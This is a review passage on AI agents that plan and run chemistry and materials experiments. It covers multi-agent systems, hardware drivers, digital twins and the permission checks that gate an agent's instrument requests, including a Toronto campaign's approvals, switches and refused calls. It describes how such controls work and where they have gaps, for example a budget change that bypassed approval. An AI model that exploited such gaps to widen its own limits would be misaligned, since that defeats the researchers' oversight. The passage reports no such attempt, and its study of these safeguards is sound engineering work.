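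In its main laboratory test, Coscientist had to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It had a liquid-handling robot and a plate of stock solutions that included several possible starting materials, two catalysts and two bases. The agent looked up the reactions, picked suitable partners, calculated volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program failed because it used the wrong name for a heater-shaker command, and the device was newer than GPT-4's training data. Coscientist consulted the documentation and corrected the program, and later analysis found the expected product of both reactions. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions about the chemistry. The test did not include a search for better conditions, and Coscientist's optimisation tests used data chemists had already collected.

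*A multi-agent-driven robotic AI chemist enabling autonomous chemical research on demand* (2024) describes ChemAgents, a system in which a Task Manager interacts with the researchers and coordinates four specialist agents. The Literature Reader has a database of papers, the Experiment Designer a library of protocols, the Computation Performer a library of models, and the Robot Operator an automated laboratory. All the agents run on Llama-3-70B, an open model that a laboratory can host itself. The system completed six tasks, from simple synthesis to the discovery and optimisation of functional materials, with what its developers call "minimal human intervention".

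Some of the same researchers later divided the work by authority instead of scientific specialty. *Supervised multi-agent discovery of high-entropy layered double hydroxides* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate layers for coordination, validation and execution, and supervised gates for riskier actions. The system found a five-metal catalyst that turns ethanol into acetate with more than 97% selectivity.

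MARS is a much larger hierarchy. The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built it with 19 language-model agents and 16 specialised tools, as described in SIAT's *Knowledge-Driven Autonomous Materials Research via Collaborative Multi-Agent and Robotic System* (2026). The agents belong to five groups, and Scripps AI Enablement's *MARS*, an online summary of the project, explains how work passes between them:

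1. The Orchestrator receives a person's request, divides it into tasks and sends each task to an administrator agent in the relevant group.
2. The Scientist group searches a specially built knowledge base and proposes a design.
3. In the Engineer group, one agent rewrites the design in a standard data format, another writes the robot code, and a third reviews the code for safety.
4. The Executor group runs a robotic workstation and a mobile robot, which make and measure the samples.
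5. The Analyst group interprets the results and sends suggested changes back to the Orchestrator, which starts the next round.

MARS optimised a recipe for perovskite nanocrystals within ten rounds. It also designed a perovskite composite that survives in water, with a layered structure inspired by cell membranes. According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, the design took 3.5 hours of system time, against four to six months by the conventional manual route. The summary gives the speed-up as about 60 times, but four months is more than 800 times as long as 3.5 hours, or about 200 times as long counting only 40-hour working weeks. The figures probably cover different parts of the work. No human team did the same job alongside MARS, so the comparison is also between a measured run and a typical project.

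*"AI Scientist Team" Accelerates the Creation of New Materials* (Luo, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports a similar cut from four months to four hours for functional materials such as microcapsules, tiny shells that hold another substance. According to the article, the team has used MARS to develop processes for fire-extinguishing microcapsules on a pilot production line, and several products are already on sale. If so, the system has had practical results outside the laboratory. People still set the goal, and experts can intervene through the Orchestrator. People also built the tools and knowledge base that the agents depend on.

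### Whether dividing the work helps

Removing the agents one at a time, with everything else unchanged, would show what gets worse without each one. Neither SIAT nor Scripps AI Enablement reports such a test for MARS, so the MARS results do not show whether the system needs all 19 agents or would do as well with three.

*AutoLabs* provides the most detailed comparison. In the multi-agent version, a supervisor delegates to five specialists, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add steps such as heating and stirring, and write the final procedure. In the single-agent version, one model does all this work. The researchers compared 20 configurations, varying the number of agents, the language model, the calculation tools and the method of self-checking. Each configuration wrote procedures for five experiments, ten times each. The researchers scored these against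 correct procedures written by hand, so the scores measure how well the configurations plan experiments, not how well the procedures work in the lab.

The choice of language model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, cut the error in chemical amounts by 75% for single agents and 83% for multi-agent systems. In one request, GPT-4o treated a 1% stock solution of an additive as if it were the pure additive. To make 500 microlitres with 0.2% additive, a robot needs 1 microlitre of pure additive, or 100 microlitres of stock. With this mistake, it would add only 1 microlitre of stock, a hundredth of the amount needed.

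The number of agents had a less clear effect. A multi-agent system with tools, self-checks and o3-mini throughout had the smallest error in amounts, about 3% of the range of correct values. Its single-agent version was the most accurate at choosing steps, scoring 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary steps.

Agents using o3-mini also relied less on the division of work. They took shorter routes through the team, rarely used the calculation tools, and called the specialist for final steps only once. Both models are now old. If the pattern holds, current models would need specialists even less for this kind of planning.

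Passing work along can also introduce errors. In one experiment, an agent had to ask a tool for the concentration of "28% ammonia" but entered only "ammonia", so the tool returned the wrong value and the calculated amounts were wrong too.

SIAT's next system, MatBrain, has two models instead of 19 agents. *A collaborative agent with two lightweight synergistic models for autonomous crystal materials research* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model, Mat-R1, reasons about materials while a smaller one, Mat-T1, operates databases and simulation software. The pair did better than Mat-R1 alone on all seven computational tasks. Attaching Mat-T1 to a much larger general model, DeepSeek-R1, also helped. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to use the tools itself improved its results on basic tasks by 10–20% but failed on harder ones, such as predicting magnetic order.

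These tests are good evidence that training a model to use the tools helps, but weaker evidence that having two models helps, because removing Mat-T1 also removes its training. A better test of the split would compare the pair with a single model trained to do both jobs. Shi Tongyu, one of the researchers, gave a more limited reason for the split in Xinhua's *Chinese researchers unveil lightweight dual-model AI agent for materials research* (2026), saying that it is hard for "a single lightweight model" to do both well and that very large models are expensive to run. MatBrain runs on a workstation that costs about $15,000, while the researchers put the hardware for a large model at about $600,000. A laboratory that can pay for a large model has less reason to divide the work.

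Giving agents different roles may still make a search more varied. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel Conductors* (2026) compared agents in real experiments on materials that conduct lithium ions. An agent told to look for abnormal results tended to keep the same elements and adjust how it made the material, while agents told to look for patterns more often added new elements. After a promising discovery, the abnormality agent quickly concentrated on that region of the search, while the pattern-finding agents' results kept fluctuating from batch to batch. The Liverpool model, which settled on one family of mixtures, might have benefited from working with a second agent that had different instructions.

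### Live agents and generated scripts

The configuration must also specify whether the agent or agents stay involved after the first run. With a live agent, the language model reads each result or batch and decides what to do next. Alternatively, an agent can write a fixed script for ordinary software to run. The loop is still closed if that script includes a Bayesian optimiser.

A script is easier to repeat than a live agent's decisions. Given the same results and the same random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), it chooses the same next experiment every time, and a chemist can read it before the experiment starts. Boiko and colleagues found that Coscientist's choice of reagents changed from run to run, although it made no chemical mistakes. The AutoLabs team also noticed that a model could forget its original instructions in a long conversation, which matters for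 a campaign that lasts days.

Another laboratory with a full log of a live agent's reactions can repeat them and check the yields. But if the laboratory ran the campaign again from the start, the agent might choose different reactions and end with different conditions. One successful campaign is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would do in the next.

Unlike a script, a live agent can deal with events nobody planned for. Coscientist could repair its heater-shaker command because the model was still available when the program failed. A script without a rule for that error would have stopped or, worse, continued with unheated vials. Scripts also repeat their mistakes, as the droplet program did until the Óptima agent reviewed its results.

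Laboratories can combine the two. In *AutoLabs*, a language model writes the procedure in a simple, structured format, then mostly fixed code translates it into the robot's long instruction file. The researchers found that fixed code could do this translation without errors, while a language model could still make errors after several rounds of correction. The yield campaign could use a similar split. It has only three numerical settings, so a script could choose and run the 40 search reactions, and software could call a live agent when a run failed. A suspicious blank would still go to the chemist, as the specification requires.

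## Turning a computed plan into a physical experiment

AutoLabs converts a structured procedure into a robot's instruction file, which is one step in a longer process. A plan starts as a sentence or a row of numbers, then becomes a structured protocol, then commands to particular devices, and finally the movement of pumps, arms and heaters. The results come back through sensors and data files. Information can be lost at every conversion, often without an error message.

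A language model produces only text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to run an experiment. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes the harness as a loop that translates the model's responses into instructions for the experimental tools and repeats until the model indicates that the task is done or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. The model therefore usually determines when an experiment is finished, based only on what the devices send back.

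### One instruction, there and back

For run 14 of the yield campaign, the agent might keep the catalyst at 2% and lower the temperature. Its plan would be "add 0.1 mL and heat to 60 °C". The table lists the steps from that instruction to the vial and back to the agent.

| Stage | What exists at this stage | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Add 0.1 mL and heat to 60 °C" | Which liquid, which vial, how long to heat, whether to stir |
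| Structured protocol | Add 0.1 mL of catalyst solution to vial 14, seal, heat at 60 °C for 30 minutes while stirring | Units, if a field holds only a number |
| Driver call | Dispense 100 microlitres at block position 6; set the block to 60 | The vial's identity, because the command names only a position; the device's current state |
| Movement | A plunger travels, a heating element warms the block | Whether any liquid moved |
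| Sensor reading | Block at 60.0 °C | The temperature of the liquid, and when it got there |
| Raw file | A chromatogram labelled "well B2" | The link between well B2 and vial 14 |
| Sample record | Vial 14, its conditions, its file and its yield | Whatever nobody wrote down |

The catalyst solution contains 0.2 moles per litre, so 0.1 mL holds 0.02 millimoles, or 2% of the 1.00 millimole of compound A in the vial. The robot's pipette works in microlitres. If the protocol passes on only the number 0.1, the robot is told to dispense a thousandth of the intended volume, which most pipettes would reject as too small to measure. A mistake about time is harder to catch. If the heater's software counts in seconds and receives the number 30, meant as minutes, it heats the vial for half a minute. This is a valid setting, so the chemist sees only a poor yield. Storing "30 min" as a single value avoids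 the problem, provided that the receiving software reads the unit.

A driver is the software through which a program reads a device's state and changes its settings. Some drivers reply as soon as the device accepts a command, so a heater's driver may reply well before the heater is hot. A block that warms by 5 °C a minute takes seven minutes to get from 25 °C to 60 °C. If the program starts a 30-minute timer when the driver replies, the vial spends only 23 minutes at 60 °C. If the block is still warm from the previous batch, the vial gets nearly the full 30 minutes. The program records both runs as "60 °C, 30 minutes", so the optimiser treats the difference in yield as noise.

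A device can also carry out a command exactly and still not deliver the intended liquid. The pipette's motor registers the correct plunger travel whether the pipette drew up catalyst solution or air. A balance under the vial would distinguish the two, because 0.1 mL of this solution weighs about 0.1 grams, but it would not distinguish catalyst solution from plain solvent.

When results return to the agent, the main danger is that they will be matched to the wrong samples. Suppose the robot moves some of each mixture into a 96-well plate and someone loads the plate into the chromatograph the wrong way round. The instrument then records the contents of well B2 as those of G11. All 96 readings look normal but are assigned to the wrong samples. A barcode scanned at each instrument guards against this and starts a provenance record, a stored chain linking each reported result to the sample, the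 instrument run and the raw file.

The record should hold the measured conditions as well as the requested ones. If a heating block's sensor reads 60 °C while the liquid is at 57 °C, the error does little harm inside one laboratory, because the best setting found on that block still works there. It matters when another laboratory sets its own block to 60 °C and gets a different yield. Stanford University's *Study finds reproducibility is key to AI-driven science* (2026) reports a case in which four laboratories tested the same catalyst, got inconsistent results, and traced the differences to their methods.

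Protocols don't record some of the practical knowledge that experiments depend on. Powder from one supplier may cake, or one corner of a heating block may run cool, and the people who work in the lab adjust for it without thinking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* notes more generally that language models have much of the knowledge in papers and textbooks but lack this practical knowledge, which scientists build up over years of practice and failure.

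### A programming language for synthesis

Chemists have tried to solve part of this problem by writing procedures that machines can read. In 2019, Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow reported the Chemputer, a robot that connects ordinary laboratory glassware with pumps and valves. It made three drugs, including sildenafil, without human intervention during the syntheses.

The group's chemical description language, XDL, stores a procedure as a list of steps that a chemist would recognise, such as adding, stirring, heating, filtering and evaporating. The step for adding has separate fields for the vessel, the reagent and the volume with its unit. One heating step brings a vessel to a temperature, and another holds it there for a stated time, so anyone who writes "heat to 60 °C" in XDL has to choose between them.

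XDL steps don't mention individual pumps or valves. A separate file, the graph, lists the equipment in a particular laboratory and the connections between its parts. A compiler combines the steps with the graph. To add 0.1 mL of catalyst solution, it looks up which bottle holds the solution, finds a path from there to the reactor, and works out the valve positions and pump strokes. If there is no path, or if the procedure calls for heating and the reactor has no heater, compilation fails before any liquid moves. Another laboratory can use the same procedure with its own graph. Cronin's group and Jason Hein's group in Vancouver tried this in 2024, running XDL procedures on four hardware systems in the two laboratories, with yields of up to 90% per step.

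Language models can write XDL too. In 2023 Naruki Yoshikawa and colleagues in Toronto had a model translate plain English into XDL while a rule-based checker returned every error to the model until the procedure was valid. This removes malformed instructions, but it doesn't establish that 60 °C is a sensible temperature or that the bottle listed in the graph as catalyst solution contains it, which depends on the person who filled the bottle.

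### Device commands and the Model Hardware Standard

An XDL procedure still needs lower-level software to operate the pump. Each manufacturer has its own commands, and a laboratory that buys a new instrument may need a specialist to connect it. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) to make instruments easier for agents to connect to and operate. It had begun the work with Janelia, a biology research campus in Virginia.

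MHS defines a standard kind of driver built around simple commands. A "read" gets a value, such as the heating block's temperature, and a "write" changes one, such as its target temperature. To heat vial 14, an agent would write 60 to the target and keep reading the temperature until the block reached it. Each driver also announces its device on the network in a common format so that agents can find it.

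The device description is more unusual. Users add tags in ordinary language or answer an agent's questions about their set-up, and the driver uses this information to generate a reference file. The file lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. It can also hold facts that the control code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users could also record that one corner of the block runs 3 °C cool, but they would have to think to add it.

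An agent can reach the driver through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting language models to software tools), through typed commands, or through code files. Code files are for work that is too fast or too long for a model to reason about at every step. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked a camera image to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the controls. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command.

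MHS sets operating limits at the device level. This suits a heater's maximum temperature, which should hold whatever the agent requests, but not limits that depend on the experiment. For example, 60 °C is an ordinary setting for a heating block, but acetone boils at 56 °C, so a sealed vial of it builds up pressure at that setting. The heating block's driver has no information about the vial's contents, so only a check with access to the sample record could stop the command. Two devices can also collide while each is within its own limits, for instance when a robot arm reaches into a plate reader whose drawer is shut.

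At least two standards exist for integrating such devices, although Anthropic writes that "so far there has been no standardized way to integrate" them. SiLA 2, from a consortium of laboratory suppliers and users, represents each instrument as a server with a list of commands and properties. Other software can find the server on the network and read a formal description of each command, including units and permitted values. OPC UA comes from factory automation and organizes a machine's readings, settings, functions and alarms in a structure that other programs can browse. Its LADS extension adapts it to laboratory instruments.

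Anthropic's claim that integration is slow is better supported, because support for these standards is patchy and many instruments still come only with the manufacturer's own program. MHS mostly adds a plain-language description for an agent that has never used the device. The two approaches could work together, since MHS accepts any device with a programmable interface and somebody could presumably write an MHS driver on top of a SiLA 2 server. Anthropic mentions neither standard in its announcement and does not say whether such a driver would preserve the original units, limits and error codes.

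According to Anthropic, MHS cuts integration time from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The evidence comes from early partners. At Janelia, one scientist integrated a microscopy rig that had needed seven vendor programs. At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers connected instruments on three computers with incompatible interfaces and ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. None of the early projects is a chemical synthesis. MHS cannot yet control devices without a programmable interface, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. In one case, Claude mistook foam in protein samples for a software bug.

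### Google's furnace

Even with a good driver, getting a furnace to produce the intended material can be difficult. In chemical vapour deposition, a heated tube turns the ingredients into vapour, gas carries the vapour to a flat surface, and a thin crystal grows there. Published recipes often fail on a different furnace because the result depends on tube size, gas flow and the exact position of the materials. Researchers can spend weeks or months adjusting a recipe.

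Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues at Google (2026) used such a furnace in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*. The paper extends Co-Scientist, a set of cooperating agents that run on Google's Gemini models, from proposing hypotheses to working with real experiments. Machine Heart (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, gives many of the practical details in *AI Has Begun Doing Experiments Itself*.

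The researchers described the structure of their home-built furnace and the chemicals in stock to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, and let it choose everything else. Within minutes it produced a recipe and translated it into machine code that could control the furnace. Three semiconductors, molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, each grew as a single layer on the first attempt, in a process that took about an hour. The team had never grown the last two in this furnace. At least five repeat experiments supported the result.

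People still loaded the samples by hand, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarises an article from the technology outlet The Decoder. The crystals from these fast recipes were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised ones, and Schmidgall said it was unknown whether the recipes would work in other laboratories. The experiment was a fairly convincing test of how well a model could adapt well-studied chemistry to one furnace, but it was not a closed loop, because a first-attempt success involves no feedback.

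The second, harder project involved MXenes, which are layered materials a few atoms thick. The usual way to make the best-known MXene, the titanium carbide Ti₃C₂Tₓ, uses hazardous etching chemicals. Vapour deposition can avoid the etching, but known routes use titanium tetrachloride, which is toxic and reacts with air. The researchers asked Co-Scientist for a safer route. It proposed hexachloroethane as an ingredient and specified amounts, positions, gas flows, a substrate and a temperature profile.

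Co-Scientist generated 272 candidate plans. Researchers selected high-ranking ones, developed them further, and obtained a layered crystal after 25 rounds of experiments with human feedback. The agents did the chemical planning and a semi-automated furnace grew the crystals, but people chose which plans to test, so this was not a closed loop either.

When the team tried to make the material again, only 11.5% of attempts succeeded. Machine Heart reports that the main cause of the failures was oxygen leaking in through poor seals and that the AI's chemistry was not to blame. After the researchers cleaned the quartz tube, replaced the sealing rings and improved their maintenance routine, the success rate rose to 68%.

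A leak like this can badly damage a search. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 11.5%, a correct recipe fails three times in a row 69% of the time. At a 68% success rate, that happens about 3% of the time. An agent that drops a recipe after three failures would therefore discard most of its correct recipes on the leaky furnace. The temperatures and gas flows could all have been right and accurately reported, since the fault was in a rubber ring whose condition nobody had recorded.

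"Success" here means making the same layered material again, but that material has not been conclusively identified. Its X-ray diffraction pattern, electron microscopy images and elemental composition resemble those of Ti₃C₂Tₓ. According to the paper's abstract, further experiments are needed to confirm the atomic structure. The yield was also low and the product heavily oxidised. Repairing the seals made the process more repeatable, but a process can be repeatable without producing the intended material.

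### Toronto's self-building laboratory

Google's team gave an AI model a description of one furnace. A group led from the University of Toronto went further and had agents build a working model of the laboratory itself (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, *Self-Building Labs*, first published in October 2026). The system runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and is meant for experiments that a laboratory's existing software cannot yet perform.

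The system first builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory that it keeps synchronized with the real one. A user supplies photographs, model numbers and the addresses of any devices that software can already control. The agent looks for an existing 3D model of each device and, if none exists, builds one from manuals and images, with joints for doors and other moving parts. It then arranges the devices in a virtual room. A camera on the robot's wrist takes pictures from several positions, and the agent shifts the virtual equipment until the simulated views match the real ones.

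Each simulated device accepts the same commands as the physical one but has a different network address, so the agent can rehearse a procedure in the twin and then send the same commands to the laboratory by changing the address. A monitoring program also reads the real devices and updates their counterparts in the twin.

Rehearsal in the twin worked well for carrying objects. The twin includes the shape of the bench, so a planning program can find a collision-free path for the arm, and the real arm can often follow it directly. Rehearsal was not enough for gripping and inserting, because an error of a millimetre or so in the twin can push a plate into the rim of its holder, so the agent had to practise these on the real robot with force sensors. The arm moves down slowly, stops when it feels resistance, shifts sideways until the measured load falls, and then continues. Loading a plate into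 a chromatograph built for human hands was especially awkward, since the robot had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer and work out how far it had opened.

Having the language model reason through every movement was too slow for chemistry, so once a procedure worked repeatedly, the agent saved it as a script with fixed actions, sensor conditions and recovery steps. The script runs without the model and calls it only when conditions differ from those the script was written for.

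The main physical demonstration made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. The plate had 96 wells. The recipes combined four levels of a stabilising ingredient, three levels of a sulfur source and four levels of acidity, which makes 48 combinations, or enough for two wells each. The work went as follows:

1. People prepared the stock solutions, pipetted them into a source plate and placed it on the liquid-handling robot.
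2. The agent queried the robot, sealer and plate reader to find out what they could do, fitted the chemistry to them, and wrote a protocol of 236 commands.
3. It tested the protocol in a simulator that matched the robot's software version, then froze the file by recording a digital fingerprint of its contents. The control software would reject any altered version.
4. The robot carried out the commands in order. The system recorded the device's state before each one and confirmed afterwards that motion had stopped.
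5. An arm on a rail carried the plate to the sealer and then to the reader in 19 stages, putting it down once on the way to change its grip.
6. The reader held the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured its absorption and glow.

A human operator supplied the initial information and approved the plan before it ran. The user also had to approve trial and error on the real robot, and people could stop the whole workflow at any time through a separate control.

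These precautions address several of the losses in the vial example. The frozen file stops the protocol from changing between review and execution, and the readings before and after each command prevent one step from starting before another has finished. But confirming that motion has stopped doesn't confirm that liquid moved. Some data were also missing from the return path. The temperature trace on Bai and colleagues' project page has gaps where the system logged nothing, so the record of "60 °C for eight hours" is incomplete.

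The wells at pH 10, the highest pH tested, glowed most strongly, and the glow in the best well was still increasing at the last measurement. The best conditions may well lie beyond the pH range and the time that the plate covered. The run was a single screen with no follow-up plate, and it showed that an agent can assemble the means to run an experiment.

The researchers also gave the system an existing flow-chemistry robot, RoboChem-Flex. On this robot, it built a model of 28 published fluid channels in about 90 minutes and later ran ten photochemical reactions under expert supervision. The agent could not tell from camera images how deep a needle should go into a vial, so an operator had to help. When a vial holder was missing, the agent designed and 3D-printed one, and a robot arm installed it.

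### How far simulation can replace a trial

A simulated trial is much better at showing that a plan will fail than that it will work. If an arm hits a shelf in an accurate twin, it will also hit the shelf in the laboratory, so the simulation can reveal the collision without damaging equipment. A plan that succeeds in simulation has been tested only against what the twin models, which in the Toronto system is chiefly shapes, positions, device states and liquid volumes.

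Within that range, simulation can be very accurate once it has been calibrated against real measurements. The agent on RoboChem-Flex used sensor readings to fit a model of how liquid and gas move through the tubing. Bai and colleagues then tested the model on twelve journeys of 5 to 10 minutes not used for fitting, and every prediction was within 1.4 seconds. For a pump programme with a 45-second pause, the model predicted that liquid would be at the outlet for 94.60 seconds, and the sensors recorded 94.48. A chemist could use such a model to compare pump programmes without running each one. However, the tests used a plain solvent with the reaction lamp off, so they give no information about how much product would form.

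Liquid handling can be checked in a similar way. *Design, Experiment and Error Correction, All by Itself* (Zhang Mengran, *Science and Technology Daily*, 2026) describes VERID, a Google research prototype for biology. Its digital twin tracks the volume and reagent in each well and the number of pipette tips left. Before sending a command, it checks for collisions, pipettes that would draw air, and containers of the wrong type. Tracking volumes and tips cannot show whether a molecule recognises its target, however. In one screen for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, the system identified an apparently better candidate, but a physical control showed that it did not really recognise the protein.

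The Toronto twin did not predict which wells of the cadmium sulfide plate would glow, so the plate had to be tested physically. Google's furnace needed physical trials for the same reason. A simulation built from the researchers' description would have had a properly sealed tube, because they believed the tube was sealed, and any result it gave for the hexachloroethane recipe would have left out the oxygen. A twin could include a leak, but someone would first have to suspect one and measure it.

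The same limit applies to device faults. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure. A digital twin that copies its state from such a device copies the mistake. Extra sensors helped more than extra simulation. Force readings made fine insertion possible, and optical sensors on the tubing made it possible to check the fluid model.

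Several of the Toronto group's larger demonstrations exist only in simulation. They include a search through 10,000 combinations of equipment position and grasp angle for a cramped glovebox, a workflow in which several robots share a rack of six vials, and a robot that takes samples by lift to another floor of a building still under construction. These are useful as designs, since the glovebox search, for example, could keep people from bolting down equipment in the wrong place. The researchers have not yet measured whether the self-building approach saves engineering work overall.

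*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the quality of a proposal, its execution and its physical validation as separate, and warns that a successful software run does not confirm a scientific result. It therefore makes sense to screen out impossible movements and volumes in simulation, which takes few resources, and keep the scarce physical trials for testing the chemistry and the condition of the equipment.

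Some trials can be very small. University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes a machine that deposits thin films in a vacuum, where traces of gas and slight differences between substrates make results hard to repeat. The machine begins each experiment by depositing a very thin calibration film, which its algorithm uses to estimate the hidden conditions of that run.

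## Which actions an agent may take, and how they are checked beforehand

A person approved the plan for all 236 commands before the Toronto quantum-dot plate ran. Few laboratories could have a person approve each round of a campaign that lasts days, so laboratories use ordinary software to allow or refuse the agent's requests. This software applies rules, called permission checks, to each request before it reaches an instrument. An agent has permission to act if its request passes every check, regardless of what its prompt allows.

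The actions an agent may take can change during a campaign. Chen and colleagues write the set of permitted actions at step t as A(hₜ), where hₜ is the history of what the agent has done and observed so far. For example, an agent may add 1 mL of solvent to an empty 2 mL vial, but not after two additions of 0.8 mL, because the vial would overflow. The command is the same in both cases, so the check also needs a record of what the vial already contains.

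### Three kinds of check

An operational check determines whether the method is on the approved list, the sample exists, the request fits the budget and the instrument is free. A chemical check determines whether the mixture or the conditions are hazardous. A scientific check determines whether the experiment is worth doing. Each request in this table passes two of these checks and fails the third.

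| Request | Operational | Chemical | Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a promising new vial while a colleague's samples are running | Fails: the instrument is in use | Passes | Passes |
| Rinse the needle with acid into a waste bottle that contains bleach | Passes: rinsing is an approved method | Fails: the two release chlorine gas | Passes: a clean needle prevents carry-over |
| Run the best conditions a sixth time while most of the range is untested | Passes | Passes | Fails: another repeat adds almost nothing |

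A laboratory with only operational checks would carry out the second and third requests.

Operational checks are the easiest to automate, because the laboratory's software already holds the facts they need. Scientific checks are the hardest. A program that refused any run whose expected improvement fell below some threshold would also refuse blanks and known-answer samples, which will never beat the best yield. A sixth repeat of the same experiment can also be sensible if the chemist is about to publish the result. In practice, a person does much of the scientific check in advance by approving the objective and the budget, and the rest depends on the agent's own judgement.

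### The Toronto oxidant screen

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, University of Toronto, November 2026) describes operational checks on a real instrument in unusual detail. The instrument combines a liquid chromatograph, which separates a mixture, with a mass spectrometer, which measures the masses of the molecules in each separated part. A light detector also records how strongly each part absorbs light. Measuring one sample once is called an injection.

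The reaction joins two molecules of p-toluidine into 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, a dye in which a pair of nitrogen atoms links two carbon rings. The agent proposed comparing six options for the oxidant the reaction needs: hydrogen peroxide, Oxone, ammonium persulfate, potassium permanganate, and bleach with either of two helper compounds, TEMPO and TEMPOL. Each would run at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents (units of oxidant per unit of p-toluidine). With four controls, that made 28 wells on a 96-well plate. Each well's name combines a letter for the oxidant with a number for the amount, so E4 is permanganate at 4 equivalents.

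People did all the wet chemistry. Chemists reviewed the agent's design, and the team pipetted every reaction into its well by hand. After shaking the plate for 16 hours, the team stopped the reactions, added a fixed amount of a reference compound to each well, filtered the wells one by one and put the plate into the instrument. The agent then controlled only the measurements, much like the agent that chooses among 200 finished polymer films.

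The researcher told the agent what the campaign needed, and the agent drafted its limits, including the permitted wells, the instrument method and the number of injections. The limits appeared on a card with options to approve or deny them, and one approval covered the whole campaign. A separate switch controlled whether the agent could use the instrument at all, and the researcher could turn it off at any time.

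Each request to measure a well then went through four stages:

1. Software on the laboratory server checked that the request was complete, that no emergency stop was active, that the switch was on, and that the request fitted the approved limits.
2. The record-keeping software checked that the sample existed and belonged to one of the researcher's projects. It opened a measurement record before the run joined the queue.
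3. A device service on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument, so that two users could not send it competing runs. It also checked the method against its own list, the length of the queue and the state of the instrument.
4. Immediately after submission, the software read the instrument's status to catch a run that had failed to start.

When a measurement finished, a background program copied the file into the project and started the agent again. The agent re-read the saved records each time instead of relying on its earlier conversation, so the campaign could continue after a software restart.

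As Liu and colleagues describe these stages, both the server and the device service check the method, but only the server checks the budget and the permitted wells. A bug in the server could therefore let the agent measure too many wells or the wrong ones, although the device service would still block an unapproved method.

### What the checks refused

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

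| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's switch was off | 1 | A measurement before the researcher had allowed any |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same plate |
| Another session had reserved the instrument | 2 | Two sets of runs competing for it |
| The agent had just made an identical call | 3 | An endless loop of resubmissions |
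| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending budget twice on one well |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 runs in the queue |

Each refusal came with an error message giving the reason, and the agent changed its approach. For example, when the switch was off, it posted its request in the project room for the researcher to review.

Only 12 of the agent's 465 calls (2.6%) were refused, but most of the 465 only read files, analysed data or wrote notes. Ten of the refusals were of requests to measure a well, and 31 measurements went ahead. By that count, roughly a quarter of the agent's attempts to use the instrument were refused.

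The 12 refusals prevented confusion more than danger. None concerned the budget or a forbidden well, and the agent never submitted an unapproved method. The campaign was therefore a fair test of the rules for sharing an instrument, but it tested the campaign limits poorly because no request broke them. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results, and the checks refused little or nothing.

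The plate gave usable data from 26 of its 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two, B2 and C4, as probable failed sample transfers. Permanganate produced far more dye than any other oxidant, and its best well, E4, reached about 30% of the theoretical yield. The best wells for Oxone and the two bleach mixtures reached only 7–8% of E4's result, and the researchers could not rank those three because the measurement uncertainty was about 13%. The bleach mixtures used up nearly all the starting material, p-toluidine, but made little dye, so an agent told to maximise the amount used up would have picked the wrong oxidant.

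Each reaction ran in a single well. Permanganate gave 30% as much dye as E4 at 0.5 equivalents, 78% at 1 and 27% at 2. The amount of dye might really rise and then fall like this, or somebody might have pipetted one well badly, and without duplicate reactions the data can't show which. Every injection passed the operational checks, but whether the plate needed duplicates was a scientific question, settled before any software check applied.

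### A change of budget with no route through approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step.

This caused no harm. The researcher had every right to change the limit, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the old limit would have been enough. The gap matters because the server compares each request with whatever limit is in the record. If the wrong person or program can write to that record, the budget check will still work but will enforce the wrong limit. The agent had no authority to change its own limits, and Liu and colleagues report no attempt to do so. But researchers often change their minds once results come in, and if they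 have no approved way to change a limit, they are more likely to use an unapproved one. The obvious fix is to send amendments through the same card, showing the old and new values, and to let only the approval software write to the limits.

The budget covered only injections made within the campaign. Before the campaign was approved, the agent had already made 11 single injections, which the switch alone allowed, and one injection of plain solvent had been made during method development. These 12 did not count towards the limit, so the total was 32. A laboratory that wants to protect an instrument's time or a scarce sample would need a limit on all injections as well as one on the campaign.

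Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop during the campaign, so it provides no evidence that either works under real conditions. The emergency stop is designed to block new requests and keep the agent from resuming until a person releases the stop, but an injection already in progress continues. That seems adequate for an instrument drawing 0.2 microlitres of a dilute sample. A furnace or a reactor would need a stop that also acts on the process under way. The researchers have also not yet tested a campaign in which a predefined bad result pauses the work and alerts a person.

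### Replaying the plate with smaller budgets

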